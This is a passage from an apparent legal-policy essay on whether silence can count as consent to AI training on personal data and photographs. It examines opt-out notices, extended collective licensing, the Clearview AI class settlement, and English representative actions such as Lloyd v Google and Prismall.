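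Another Commission proposal could have affected the strangers in the photographs more directly. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, data with names replaced by codes would no longer be personal data for a company that could not re-identify the people concerned. A developer might have used such a rule to argue that the GDPR did not protect the people the developer found hardest to identify. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council decided to keep the existing definition of personal data.

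### The argument from silence

Whatever happens to the amendments, developers will keep citing announcements and objection forms. The argument is roughly that people could have learned of the training, that refusing was easy, and that refusing still works after training, so nobody loses much by being slow. If people stay silent under those conditions, the argument goes, the best explanation is that they accept the training, so their silence permits it.

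Silence can amount to consent in some settings. In *Tacit Consent and Political Obligation* (1976), the philosopher A. John Simmons gives the example of a chairman who tells a board that the next meeting will move to another time and asks for objections. If nobody speaks, everyone has agreed. Simmons argues that the board members' silence counts as consent because they know they are being asked, have a definite period in which to answer, can object easily and won't suffer badly for it. The four premises of the developer's argument are meant to show that the same conditions hold for millions of people.

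The photograph case is a hard test for them. In the EU, the developer would probably fail regardless of what it announced, because face data used to identify people is specially protected, and legitimate interests are not enough to justify using it. But the argument doesn't depend on the type of data, so we can still ask how well it would hold up if the law allowed it.

People need to learn that a company is training a model on data about them, not only that it is training one. The 20 million people with email addresses could learn this if they opened the message. The 50 million who are identifiable but have no known address might read about the dataset in the news, but they would have to guess whether they were in it. A stranger in the background of someone else's picture could read the whole announcement without knowing that it concerned them.

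A developer might reply that everyone should assume they are included. That is fair for a language model trained on much of the public web, and the Garante's estimate that the whole Italian population might be affected supports it. The assumption is less reasonable for a collection of 100 million photographs, because most people in the world are not in it.

Refusing is easy for an account holder who can fill in a short form without giving reasons, but it is harder for everyone else. To remove a stranger's face from the dataset, the developer has to find it, so the stranger must send a photograph of themselves to the company they are trying to avoid. They must then do the same with every other developer holding a copy. Websites can block scrapers, but whoever runs the site makes that choice, and the people in its pictures may want something else.

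Whether refusal still works after training depends on what the person wants. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* calls the right to object "largely theoretical" at that point, because there is no obvious way to extract one person's contribution from a trained model. The CNIL expects developers to consider retraining, but accepts measures such as output filters where retraining would be disproportionate. A filter can stop a chatbot from repeating someone's address, but the model was still trained on it.

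A face-matching system is a slightly more hopeful case because it usually searches a gallery of stored faces that is separate from the trained model. Deleting someone from the gallery stops the system from finding them there, even if their picture had a tiny effect on the model. That would satisfy a person who doesn't want to be found, but not someone who objects to having helped build the system. That person needed to know before training began. In Meta's case, German regulators likewise told people who wanted to object to do so before 27 May.

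The weakest claim is that silence is best explained by acceptance. If the developer's message did as well as the settlement emails in the Federal Trade Commission's study, roughly 14 percent of the 20 million recipients, or 2.8 million, would open it, and about half of those, 1.4 million, would understand it. If a tenth of those who understood it objected, only about 6 percent of the silent people on the mailing list would have understood the message. Counting all 100 million people in the photographs, the figure is just over 1 percent.

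Those percentages come from emails about refunds, and a notice inside an app or a wave of news coverage would do better. But even people who understand a notice may not respond, because they mean to do it later, doubt it will make any difference, or don't trust the company to comply. In 2025, noyb commissioned a survey of 1,000 people in Germany who used Meta's services, and only 7 percent wanted Meta to use their data for AI. The sponsor is a campaign group, and "want" is a higher standard than "accept", but 7 percent is still hard to reconcile with the idea that most silent users agreed.

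Regulators outside Europe have also been unwilling to infer consent so easily. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* reports that Canadian authorities concluded in May 2026 that ChatGPT had collected users' personal data without valid consent from the outset, even though those users had chosen to use the product.

The argument also leaves out people who are not in the dataset. Someone whom the model will wrongly identify as a shoplifter ten years from now has no photograph to withdraw and nothing on the form to object to. The people in the photographs can't accept a wrongful match on someone else's behalf, even if their silence counts as consent for themselves.

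### What courts have let silence do

American law can treat silence as consent in class actions. In Phillips Petroleum v. Shutts (1985), a gas royalty case, the Supreme Court presumed that royalty owners from other states who received a letter about the suit and did nothing had consented to the Kansas court's authority. Phillips had argued that the court could bind them only if they actively agreed to take part. The Court reasoned that most people with a claim of about $100 would never fill in a form to join, and that someone who cared enough to stay out could be expected to return the opt-out form.

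The case supports training by announcement less than it appears to. The presumption applied to people who had been sent a letter at a known address. The final class excluded owners the letter could not reach, so nobody inferred anything from their silence. The silent members also stood to gain money at little risk, and a judge was responsible for protecting them. People who miss a developer's announcement, by contrast, contribute their data and usually receive no payment.

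A less famous part of the same decision limits what silence can cover. Kansas had applied its own law to every claim, although about 97 percent of the owners had no connection to the state beyond the lawsuit. One justification was that owners who stayed in the class had shown that they wanted Kansas law, but the Supreme Court gave this little weight. An owner's failure to return the form was enough to include them in the case, but not to let the court apply whichever law it liked. By analogy, someone who ignores a notice about training a photo-sorting tool hasn't agreed to a face search product built from the same pictures.

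The Google Books settlement would have treated silence as a much broader permission, letting Google sell access to out-of-print books unless their owners told it to stop. Judge Chin rejected the agreement in 2011. He found that the class had received adequate notice, but he objected to treating silence as a licence. Google had copied the books without asking, and he thought it wrong to make copyright owners come forward to protect rights they already had. He also took the roughly 6,800 opt-outs as a sign of serious opposition, and suggested that many of the problems would shrink if the settlement covered only owners who opted in.

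Chin's suggestion that owners opt in would have defeated much of the purpose, since the owners of unclaimed books are the people who don't come forward. It would have protected absent owners from having their books sold without permission, but it would also have left many of those books unavailable to anyone, including readers the owners might have welcomed.

France tried to solve the same problem with a 2012 law. The national library listed out-of-print French books from the twentieth century in a public database. If nobody objected within six months, a collecting society, which licenses works and distributes the money, could authorise digital editions. Two writers, Marc Soulier and Sara Doke, challenged the decree that put the law into effect, and their case reached the EU's Court of Justice.

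In its 2016 judgment, the court accepted that an author's consent can be implicit. But it held that every author must actually be informed of the future use and of how to prevent it, because otherwise they cannot form a view on it. The French scheme did not ensure that authors were individually informed. Some might never learn of the plan, so their failure to object could not count as consent.

*Soulier and Doke* is about copyright, and a developer relying on legitimate interests under the GDPR doesn't need consent, but the case is still the clearest judicial answer to the argument that silence is consent. Applied to the photograph case, it would let the developer infer consent from at most the 20 million people it could email, and only from those whom the message actually informed. It is odd that an author must be told personally before silence can count as consent to an e-book of their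 out-of-print novel, when under Article 14 a notice on a website may be enough for the use of a photograph of their face.

### Extended collective licensing

Extended collective licensing is an older way to authorise the use of works whose owners do not respond. A society that represents many copyright owners of a certain kind negotiates a licence with a user, and the law extends that licence to similar works by people who never joined. The Nordic countries developed the system in the 1960s so that broadcasters could play music without tracing every composer. The society collects the fee and is supposed to pay non-members on the same terms as members.

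Article 12 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets member states use such licences more widely. The society must already represent enough owners of the relevant kind of work. It must treat non-members equally and let them withdraw their works easily at any time. The licences are only for areas where getting permission from each owner would be so difficult that it would probably never happen. They also cover use only in the country that authorised them, which is awkward for developers who train a model in one country and sell it elsewhere.

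Article 12 requires publicity a reasonable time before anyone uses the works, but expressly does not require a message to each owner. This departs from the individual notice that the court wanted in *Soulier and Doke*. Without consent, the directive has to be justified mainly by the representative society, the payment and the right to withdraw, which is a more honest basis for including silent people than pretending that they agreed.

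Spain tried to apply the idea to AI in November 2024, when its culture ministry published a draft decree that would have let collecting societies grant extended licences for training general-purpose models. Many writers, illustrators and other creators objected that they would have to opt out of something they had never requested, and the ministry withdrew the draft in January 2025. Voluntary licences have been easier to introduce. Stim, the Swedish music society, began offering one to AI companies in September 2025, but it covers only music by the society's members, so it doesn't help people who have never heard of Stim.

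In December 2025, an Indian government committee proposed going further by letting developers train on any work they could lawfully access. Developers would pay royalties to a central body, and owners could not refuse. This is a compulsory licence rather than an extended collective one. It avoids treating silence as a choice, but only by removing the choice for all owners.

Supporters of extended licensing reply to critics that the realistic alternative is unpaid use. They have a point in the EU, where Article 4 of the same 2019 directive already lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the owner has reserved the right, which for online material must be done in machine-readable form. An author who has never heard of the rule won't have reserved the right and won't be paid, so a licence that includes the same author but sets aside some money is an improvement.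 The reply is weaker where the copying would otherwise be illegal, because the author then gives up a right to refuse that a court might have enforced. Anthropic paid about $3,000 a book in Bartz for past copying alone, and a collecting society might well have settled for less.

Who would receive the money also matters. A collecting society can pay an author it has never met because a book has a title and usually a name on the cover. If a society cannot find someone, it may hold that person's share for some years and then spend it on something else, so the people whose absence justified the scheme may get little or nothing from it.

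The biggest problem in the photograph case is that the copyright in a picture normally belongs to whoever took it. A photographers' society could license all 100 million pictures with proper publicity and an easy way to withdraw, and could pay every photographer it found. The people in the background would still have no share of the fee and no say in the licence, and they have no society of their own.

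## Conflicts of interest inside the represented group

The strangers in the background of the photographs have nobody to speak for them. Suppose a court chose as their representative an account holder who had uploaded thousands of the pictures. Even an honest and competent representative might bargain hard with the developer but give up deletion in exchange for larger payments to account holders. To guard against this, American law requires adequate representation, which means that those who act for a group must share its interests and pursue them without serious conflict.

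### Hansberry v. Lee

The requirement goes back to Hansberry v. Lee (1940), a case about racial segregation in Chicago. White property owners in one neighbourhood had drawn up an agreement not to sell or rent to Black people. It took effect only if the owners of 95 percent of the street frontage signed. One owner had earlier sued to enforce it, supposedly on behalf of all the owners, and the two sides told the court that 95 percent had signed. The true figure was about 54 percent. When Carl Hansberry, a Black businessman, bought a house in the neighbourhood, other owners sued to get his family out. The Illinois courts accepted that the 95 percent claim was false, but held that the earlier judgment bound everyone anyway because it came from a class suit.

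The US Supreme Court reversed. Some owners wanted to enforce the agreement and others wanted to be free of it, so a person suing to enforce it could not represent both groups. The Court accepted that a lawsuit can bind absent people if a party to it shares and protects their interests. But due process does not let a court bind people through a representative whose interests are not likely to match theirs.

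Adequate representation doesn't guarantee a fair result, and a representative with a conflict of interest may still strike a reasonable bargain. The conflict is nonetheless a reason to reject the bargain, because a judge often can't tell whether it is reasonable. No formula gives the right price for an untested legal claim. The best evidence is usually that someone whose only job was to get more for that group accepted the offer. If nobody had that job, the judge has to guess.

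### Clearview's database and the claims by state

The litigation over Clearview AI, a face search company, is the closest real case to the photograph hypothetical. Clearview copied pictures from public websites and used AI to measure the faces in them. A customer uploads a picture of an unknown person and gets back other pictures of that person, with links to their source pages. The company had about three billion images when The New York Times exposed its business in January 2020, and about ten billion by October 2021. Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman of the federal district court in Chicago, who oversaw eleven combined lawsuits, described the class as virtually anyone whose face had appeared on the internet.

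The complaint divided these people by state. Illinois residents had by far the strongest claims, because the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) requires a company to get written consent before it collects face data. The act sets damages at $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, and lets courts order a company to stop violating it. Residents of California, New York and Virginia relied mostly on laws against using someone's picture without permission, under which nobody had yet won a judgment over face recognition. Everyone else could only claim unjust enrichment, which seeks money that a company should not have kept, and ask the court to declare that Clearview had broken the law.

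Clearview argued that it could not afford a large payment. Wayne Andersen, the retired judge who mediated, agreed. He doubted that the company had enough money to get through a trial, and some of its lenders would be paid before the class in a bankruptcy. Negotiations failed in 2022 over Clearview's ability to pay. In 2023, the two sides agreed to tie the payment to Clearview's value. The class would receive the equivalent of a 23 percent stake, worth about $51.75 million at the company's estimated January 2024 value of $225 million.

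Clearview would have to pay the money if it listed on a stock exchange, merged or sold itself. A court-appointed settlement master could instead sell the class's right to the payment or, until 30 September 2027, demand 17 percent of Clearview's revenue since final approval. Clearview did not admit liability (Fortune, 2024) and accepted no new limits on its business. Each claimant from Illinois would get ten shares of the fund, each claimant from California, New York or Virginia would get five, and every other claimant would get one.

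None of the eight original class representatives agreed to this settlement. According to the lead lawyers, the eight's attorneys had variously proposed settling for court orders alone and spending the available cash on legal fees, litigating until Clearview went bankrupt, or pursuing its customers. The eight were no longer the lead firm's clients because a lawyer had left the firm and taken them along. In May 2024 the firm replaced them with four new representatives, all from the favoured states, and in June it asked the court to approve the settlement.

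Sixteen class members objected. Two of them, Robert Weissman and Rick Claypool, argued that nobody had represented people who belonged only to the nationwide class. The attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia also opposed the deal. Wainer's *Take It at Face Value* summarises their main complaints, which were that the deal did nothing meaningful to stop Clearview and that the money was speculative. Coleman approved the settlement in March 2025. She concluded that the objectors had shown no evidence of a conflict and that the ten, five and one shares reflected the strength of each group's claims. On appeal, the states argued that without an injunction, Clearview should at least have to offer an opt-out to the whole nationwide class, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025).

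### What one person would have received

A rough calculation illustrates how much depended on those three numbers. It uses state populations from the 2020 census, although the real class covered people who had lived in each state at any time between July 2017 and June 2024 and whose faces were in the database. Subtracting the lawyers' 39.1 percent from the $51.75 million valuation, and ignoring smaller costs, leaves about $31.5 million to divide.

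Only people who filed a claim would get anything, and the settlement's administrator expected between 65,000 and 125,000 valid claims. The last two columns assume claimants were spread across the states in proportion to population.

| Group | Population | Shares each | Each, if everyone claimed | Each, with 125,000 claims | Each, with 65,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 12.8 million | 10 | 44 cents | $1,160 | $2,231 |
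| California, New York and Virginia | 68.4 million | 5 | 22 cents | $580 | $1,116 |
| Rest of the country | 250.3 million | 1 | 4 cents | $116 | $223 |

Illinois residents would probably claim more often, since they had the most to gain, and that would lower everyone's payment. On these assumptions, the rest of the country has about 76 percent of the people and gets 35 percent of the money, or $11 million. If a lawyer for that group had negotiated two shares per person instead of one, the group would have received about $16.3 million. The extra $5.3 million would have come entirely from the four favoured states, where all the representatives lived.

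The table also shows that far fewer people would have been paid than would have given up their claims. If the class was about as large as the population, fewer than one member in 2,500 would have received any money. When Coleman considered whether there were enough people for a class action, she called the 65,000 to 125,000 expected claimants the "expected class size". The slip made no difference to that question, but it left out nearly everyone the settlement would have bound.

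### Why the appeals court rejected the settlement

The Seventh Circuit's *In re Clearview AI* (2026) vacated the approval on 13 July. Once the size of the fund was fixed, more money for one group meant less for another. The four representatives technically belonged to the nationwide class, which included everyone, but each did better if people outside the favoured states got less. No lawyer in the negotiations was responsible for those people alone. Andersen explained how the parties had arrived at 23 percent but not how anyone had arrived at ten, five and one.

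The judges thought that the groups were probably in the right order, but they found that they had no way to tell whether the ratios were fair. Equal shares would not have solved the problem, because they would have been unfair to Illinois.

The court relied on *Literary Works in Electronic Databases*, a 2011 decision of the federal appeals court in New York. Freelance writers had sued over databases that sold their articles without permission, and the settlement sorted their claims into three categories by whether and when they had registered the copyright. Claims over unregistered articles (Category C) paid least, and would be cut first if total claims exceeded an agreed limit. Every representative held a mixture of claims, and none held only Category C claims. The New York court said it knew that Category C claims were worth less, "but not by how much", and held that nobody could know this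 without independent representation for their owners.

The conflict in Clearview was, if anything, sharper. An Illinois resident gets ten shares and benefits directly from keeping everyone else at one, whereas a writer with articles in all three categories cares about the total and may not care how it is divided among them.

The usual remedy is a subclass, a part of the class with its own representative and its own lawyer. In Clearview, the representative would be someone who belongs only to the nationwide class, and the lawyer would represent nobody else in the case. The subclass's members could still be disappointed with the result. At $1,000 a person, the claims of Illinois's 12.8 million residents would come to $12.8 billion, more than fifty times Clearview's estimated value. A lawyer acting only for Illinois could use that figure to demand a ratio even worse for them than ten to one,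 but they would at least have their own lawyer to argue against it.

### Victims as shareholders

Weissman and Claypool also objected that, under the settlement, class members' payments would grow with Clearview's success at selling searches of their faces, the business they had sued over. They quoted a law review comment by Margaret Schaack, who criticised such deals for "transforming victims into shareholders". Wainer similarly notes that class members could recover money only if Clearview profited from the privacy harms that had led them to sue.

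The Seventh Circuit called these attacks thoughtful but not decisive. Their weight depended on the strength of the privacy claims people were giving up, and those claims were untested. The objectors had not identified a statute that Clearview's current practices clearly violated, and the settlement seemed to leave people free to sue under laws passed later. The value of the stake was uncertain, but the alternative was a serious risk of bankruptcy, in which even a class that won at trial might get nothing. The judges had raised this risk at the January hearing, when they pressed the objectors' lawyer to suggest a fairer deal (Bott, 2026, *7th Circ. Weighs 'Unprecedented' Clearview AI Privacy Deal*).

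The court gave related reasons for not insisting on an injunction. BIPA offered the best basis for one, but only people in Illinois had claims under it. Clearview had also settled a separate case with the American Civil Liberties Union in 2022. That agreement permanently barred the company from giving private parties access to the database except in compliance with BIPA, and it let Illinois residents opt out. The objectors could not name a biometric privacy class action outside Illinois in which a court had granted an injunction for unjust enrichment.

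I find this persuasive on whether a judge may approve such a deal, but less persuasive as a reply to someone who thinks face search is dangerous even if it is legal. One objector, Lee, told Coleman that she did not care if Clearview went bankrupt: "I want the bad behavior to be stopped". The settlement would have given Lee a small financial interest in that behavior continuing. The settlement master, who had to get as much money as possible for the class, would have had good reason to hope that Clearview grew. The Seventh Circuit mentioned the possibility of letting members sell their shares to one another, which would get uncomfortable members their money sooner but leave their faces in the database.

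The case has gone back to the district court. Biometric Update's *Court rejects deal, reopens Clearview AI lawsuit over biometric data collection* describes the parties as returning to negotiations. Public Citizen, whose lawyers represented Weissman and Claypool, lists no later step in its account, *In re Clearview AI Consumer Privacy Litigation*. News coverage up to early December 2026 has not reported a new settlement.

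If the parties reach a new deal, the district court must consider why the lawyers replaced all eight representatives, a change the appeals court called a potential "red flag". If the new deal resembles the old one, the district court must also look at Clearview's finances directly, because Coleman had approved the revenue option without examining the company's revenue.

The groups' bargaining positions may also have changed. The law firm Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) explains that people suing under BIPA in the circuit's federal courts can now recover damages only per person, not for each scan. That weakens Illinois's claim to such a large share, though at $1,000 each its residents could still ask for far more than Clearview has. Biometric Update reports that a separate California case against the company,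 Renderos v. Clearview AI, is due to go before a jury on 1 March 2027.

### Who watches the representative

In an ordinary lawsuit, clients watch their own lawyer and can fire one who ignores them. The eight original representatives in the Clearview case came closest to doing this for the class, and the case went on without them. Most absent class members have to rely on someone else to notice a problem.

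The judge is the main safeguard against these conflicts. Judge Coleman accepted that she had to act much like a fiduciary, someone with a legal duty to put the class's interests first. But by the time a judge sees a settlement, the lawyers on both sides want it approved. Coleman was reassured by the years of hard-fought litigation and by Andersen's role as mediator. Those are good signs that the lawyers had fought Clearview, but they are not evidence that anyone defended the nationwide class's interests against those of its Illinois members.

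Coleman was also reassured by how few people had complained. Only sixteen people objected and 1,008 asked to be excluded, which Coleman called remarkably low opposition. Clearview did not know who was in its database, so nobody could write to them. The administrator relied largely on online advertising and estimated that it had reached 70 percent of American adults. Opposition was low, but people would not learn from an advertisement about a face database that their state gets a tenth of what Illinois gets.

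Without the appeal by objectors Weissman and Claypool, the settlement would have stood. They needed lawyers willing to take a case in which each client's share might be worth a few hundred dollars at most, and Public Citizen, a non-profit consumer group, provided them. Objectors can persuade a court to reject a settlement, but they cannot make Clearview offer a better one.

Attorneys general have more staff and don't need to find a client. Federal law requires defendants to tell state officials about a proposed class settlement, though the officials need not respond. Many responded in this case, but Illinois and Virginia, two of the four favoured states, did not join them. Those who responded filed their brief as outsiders advising the court, so Coleman could and did overrule them.

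A court can also appoint a guardian before anyone makes a deal. In Mullane, the 1950 trust case, the most obvious conflict was between income and capital, and each side had its own guardian from the beginning. Clearview's settlement master was a weaker protection. Coleman appointed him after the parties had fixed the shares, and he acted for the whole class, so he could not argue that one part of it deserved more.

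### How lawyers' pay shapes their loyalty

Lawyers for a class usually get paid only if the class does, and out of the same money. A judge may give them a percentage of the fund or use the lodestar method, which means multiplying their reasonable hours by their hourly rates and adjusting the total for factors such as the risk they took and the result they got.

In Bartz v. Anthropic, the $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books, the two methods of calculating lawyers' fees gave very different results. The lawyers first asked for 20 percent of the settlement, or $300 million, and later lowered the request to 12.5 percent, or $187.5 million. Judge Martínez-Olguín of the US District Court for the Northern District of California valued their work at $27.1 million, including about 12,000 hours they had not yet done. The lower request was almost seven times that amount, which she considered a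 windfall. In July 2026 she awarded 3.75 times the value of their work instead, about $101.6 million, or just under 6.8 percent of the settlement. Compared with the first request, her ruling left about $198 million more for copyright owners, or roughly $410 per listed book.

She also held back a tenth of the fee until the lawyers account for how the money was distributed, and may reduce it if they work fewer hours than they projected. The three class representatives each asked for $50,000 and got $15,000. Other judges intervene less. In a $59.5 million settlement over a menstrual tracking app, a California judge complained that the lawyers were "taking money out of consumers' pockets" but cut their $19 million request by only 5 percent, according to Law360's *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal*.

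A percentage fee gives lawyers a reason to want a bigger fund, but it can also encourage them to settle too early. Suppose another 10,000 hours of work would add $10 million to a settlement. At the average rate in Bartz, about $790 an hour, that work would cost the lawyers $7.9 million, while a 25 percent fee would bring them only $2.5 million more. The class would gain $7.5 million, but the lawyers would do better to stop. Lawyers paid by the hour, however, can earn more by doing work that does nothing for the class.

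Neither method gives lawyers a financial reason to care how a class divides its money. The class's lawyers in the Clearview case would have received their 39.1 percent, about $20.2 million at the 2024 valuation, whether the nationwide class got one share or five. That is better than being paid to favour Illinois, but it gave them no financial reason to fight for a second share. They did have a financial reason to prefer money to an injunction, because their fee depended on Clearview's value and an order shutting the company down would have cost them almost all of it.

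Giving each group its own lawyer would help, but someone has to pay those lawyers. The judge in Bartz awarded no money to lawyers who said they had worked for the class's benefit but were not on the appointed team. Anyone asked to speak for a neglected group would be wise to get a formal appointment first.

### How many advocates a training decision needs

Most of the differences among the 100 million people in the photograph case don't call for a separate advocate. The Seventh Circuit requires one only if a conflict is "fundamental" rather than minor or hypothetical. It added that Clearview's nationwide class would not need a representative for each state, even though the law of unjust enrichment varies between states. Everyone in that class wants the negotiation to give the class a bigger share.

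The number of advocates needed depends on what the developer is deciding. If it is deciding only whether to train the model, the 50 million identifiable people with no known address and the 30 million in the background can probably share an advocate, since most of them have no relationship with the company and would get little from the model. Account holders need a separate advocate. A third should represent people whom the model will wrongly match, because they care mainly about errors and a payment to the people in the dataset would not help them. Courts in asbestos cases found a similar conflict between people who were already ill and people who had only been exposed.

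The first advocate's clients have conflicting interests once there is money to divide. An identifiable person may be able to prove that they are in the dataset and claim a payment, but someone whose face appears in the background usually can't. A rule that pays only proven claims would give the whole fund to the people who are easier to identify, so the group needs two advocates.

The people who will be wrongly matched may also have conflicting interests. Coleman cited the American Civil Liberties Union's statement that face recognition misidentifies Black people and other people of colour more often than white people. A developer could reduce total errors while leaving the rate for those groups high, and a single advocate for everyone at risk might accept that. Representing those groups separately would bring the number of advocates to five, and I would hesitate to add many more.

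Every extra advocate costs money and can delay an agreement. If each legal team cost $1 million, a team for every state and the District of Columbia would cost $51 million, far more than the $31.5 million the whole Clearview class would have had to share. The Supreme Court accepted in Ortiz, one of the asbestos cases, that "at some point there must be an end to reclassification with separate counsel". It is sensible to stop adding advocates when the next one would make the same demands as an existing one, or would cost more than the new group could gain.

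Some conflicts are hard to represent however many subclasses there are. A court can check where someone lived or when they registered a copyright, but it cannot easily check whether an absent person would rather have $200 or have Clearview stop searching for their face. That disagreement existed in every state in the case. Biometric Update reports that two campaign groups urged people to leave the settlement because a stake in Clearview would not protect their data. A new representative for the nationwide class might win that class a second share and still have no interest in an injunction.

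For a training decision, it may therefore be better to assign some advocates a position instead of a group. One could argue for deleting the strangers' pictures whatever the developer offers to pay, while another tries to get the best price. Neither would need to know which strangers agree with them. The decision-maker would still have to choose between the two without knowing how many people each represents.

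## When one person may sue for everyone with the same interest

American courts often deal with differences within a group by giving parts of it their own lawyers, while English courts mostly keep the group narrow. In an English representative action, one person can sue for millions of others without asking or telling them, but only if they all have the "same interest" in the claim. Courts have rejected each attempt to use this procedure against technology companies over iPhone browsing, hospital records and photographs. Most of their reasons would also apply to AI training data in general.

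### Rule 19.8

Rule 19.8 of the Civil Procedure Rules, which govern civil cases in England and Wales, allows a person to bring a claim on behalf of others who have the same interest in it. The judgment binds everyone represented unless the court orders otherwise. The rule does not limit the size of the group or require consent or notice. It gives nobody a right to opt out, although a judge can require notice or allow people to opt out where that seems desirable.

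The procedure is several centuries old. At first it was used to represent close-knit groups, such as parishioners or the tenants of a manor, who had agreed to it. Courts stopped requiring agreement when companies with hundreds of investors appeared. In 1722 the treasurer and manager of a brass-works sued its former managers for embezzlement on behalf of nearly all of its 800 proprietors. The court allowed it because there would be "no coming at justice" if every proprietor had to take part.

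Absent people have few other protections, so the same-interest condition has to protect them. It rules out conflicts in which an argument that helps some members would harm others. In a case about price-fixing by airlines, for example, flower importers who had paid inflated freight charges wanted to show that they had absorbed the cost. The businesses that bought flowers from them wanted to show that the importers had passed it on, so nobody could represent both groups. Members may differ in other ways, as long as arguing one member's case doesn't harm another's.

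In ordinary English group litigation, people must sign up, which leaves most of them out. After an employee of the supermarket chain Morrisons put colleagues' personal data online, fewer than 10,000 of about 100,000 affected workers joined the lawsuit. In a case about the price of replica football shirts, 130 of at least 1.2 million people joined. The Competition Appeal Tribunal can hear opt-out claims and award a single sum to a whole class without working out each person's loss, but only for breaches of competition law. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary of its ruling in *Lloyd (Respondent) v Google LLC (Appellant)* (2021), Parliament has not created class actions in any other field. For a complaint about personal data, rule 19.8 is the main way to include people who never respond.

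### Lloyd v Google

Richard Lloyd alleged that for several months in 2011 and 2012 Google secretly tracked about 4 million iPhone users in England and Wales and used the results to sell targeted advertising. He sued on behalf of all of them under the Data Protection Act 1998, backed by a litigation funder, a company that pays for lawsuits in return for a share of the proceeds. He suggested damages of £750 each, or about £3 billion in total.

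The users had not all suffered equally. Some browsed heavily and might have exposed months of sensitive information, while others hardly used the web. Damages are meant to put each person in the position they would have been in without the wrong, so a court would normally have to assess each user's loss. To avoid this, Lloyd claimed only for the minimum harm that every user in the class must have suffered, and argued that losing control of one's data was itself damage.

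Google objected that nobody had authorised Lloyd to give up most of other people's claims. Lloyd replied that the deadline for suing had passed, so a small uniform payment was the most they could now get. Lord Leggatt, who wrote the Supreme Court's judgment, was willing to assume that a judge could allow a representative to do this if people were able to opt out, but he didn't decide the point. It matters for anyone who represents people without asking them, because simplifying a claim to make it manageable means giving up part of it.

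The Supreme Court ruled for Google in 2021. Under the 1998 Act, "damage" meant distress or material harm such as financial loss, and the unlawful use of data was not enough by itself. Even if it had been, Lloyd would have had to show what Google did with each person's data. He proposed to prove only that each person belonged to the group, which required a single visit to a website in Google's advertising network. Google might have put a tracking file on that person's phone and never learned anything from it. Lord Leggatt concluded that a person could have charged nothing for permission to place the file without permission to collect information through it.

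The UK Supreme Court left a two-stage route open. A representative could first ask for a declaration that Google had broken the law and that anyone who suffered damage was entitled to compensation. Individuals could then rely on the declaration in their own claims. Lord Leggatt saw no legitimate objection to this in Lloyd's case, but Lloyd had not proposed it. The court noted that this was doubtless because proving each person's loss would have cost too much.

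The lower courts had disagreed over whether such a case was worth bringing. The first judge called it "officious litigation" that would mainly benefit funders and lawyers. The Court of Appeal thought it was the only way to get any compensation for what Google had allegedly done. Lloyd's claim failed on other grounds, so the Supreme Court did not have to choose between these views.

### Prismall v Google and DeepMind

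Andrew Prismall was a patient at the Royal Free Hospital in London. In October 2015 the NHS trust that runs it began sending identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients to Google and its AI company DeepMind. The companies were building Streams, an app for detecting acute kidney injury, but their contract also let them use the records for wider purposes. Nobody told the patients or asked for their consent. The UK's data protection regulator later found that the testing of the app had not fully complied with the law, and DeepMind publicly accepted it had made mistakes.

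Prismall first sued under the 1998 Act and dropped the case after Lloyd lost. He then sued for misuse of private information, a claim that judges had developed separately from the Act. Losing control of information can justify damages under this claim. But the claimant must have had a reasonable expectation of privacy and the misuse must be more than trivial, and both depend on the circumstances. The two sides agreed that the case could go ahead only if every one of the 1.6 million patients had a realistic chance of winning, so their lawyers worked hard to identify the weakest possible claimant.

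The Court of Appeal's judgment in *Prismall v Google UK Ltd* (Sharp, Davies and Dingemans, 2024) gives the example of a patient who goes to hospital with a suspected broken leg, learns that it is only bruised, takes a painkiller and posts all of this on social media. That patient has no reasonable expectation of privacy in the same facts when they appear in a medical record. Because this patient's claim would fail, Prismall could not sue for anyone, including people whose records held a diagnosis they had never mentioned to their families. Those people could still have sued individually if the deadline had not passed, though the judges stressed that they were not ruling on whether such claims were valid.

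To show that patients do make their medical information public, Google cited newspaper interviews with a new mother treated at the trust and with Prismall, who had talked about his liver transplant to encourage football fans to become organ donors. The judges found this argument unattractive from a company that had taken patients' records without their knowledge, but accepted the legal point.

A claim for a narrower group might have survived. Both sides seem to have agreed that the reasons for rejecting the claim did not apply to patients included because of X-rays or blood tests. The judges asked Prismall's barrister whether he wanted to continue for those patients alone, and he did not. Google's barrister suggested that a claim for the smaller group would not have covered the cost of the case. Prismall had not proposed a two-stage process either.

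5 Essex Chambers' *End of the road for representative information law claims* (2025), a barristers' bulletin, describes the ruling as the likely end of such claims. That seems about right for damages, but less clearly so for declarations, which neither Lloyd nor Prismall asked for.

### What a common claim is worth

In both cases, a representative who proves nothing about individual members can recover for each of them only what the member with the weakest claim could. The common claim is therefore worth the smallest claim multiplied by the number of members. The more the members' claims differ, the smaller the share of their real losses the representative can recover.

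Suppose a hospital gives a developer the records of 1,000 patients. The records reveal something serious about 100 of the patients, who could each win £2,000 in court. Another 400 could win £300 each, and the remaining 500 could win only £20 each. Together their claims are worth £330,000.

| Who is in the group | Members | Payment to each | Total recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the patients | 1,000 | £20 | £20,000 |
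| Those with claims of £300 or more | 500 | £300 | £150,000 |
| Those with claims of £2,000 | 100 | £2,000 | £200,000 |

A claim for all 1,000 patients recovers about 6 percent of what they have lost. If a court thinks £20 is too trivial to compensate, or if one of the 1,000 has no valid claim, the claim recovers nothing. Suing only for the 100 recovers ten times as much but leaves out 900 people. It also requires someone to read all 1,000 records to find the 100, which is the individual assessment that the representative was trying to avoid.

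This arithmetic doesn't apply when everyone has lost the same amount, as when a company wrongly charges all its customers the same fee. It also doesn't apply when a court can calculate the group's loss as a whole. Record companies have won damages this way from sellers of pirated music. They didn't have to prove which recordings the pirates had sold, because the court could assume that the owner of any pirated recording belonged to the group. Photographers whose pictures are all in one archive might similarly claim the price of a licence for the whole archive, though they would have to agree on how to divide the money.

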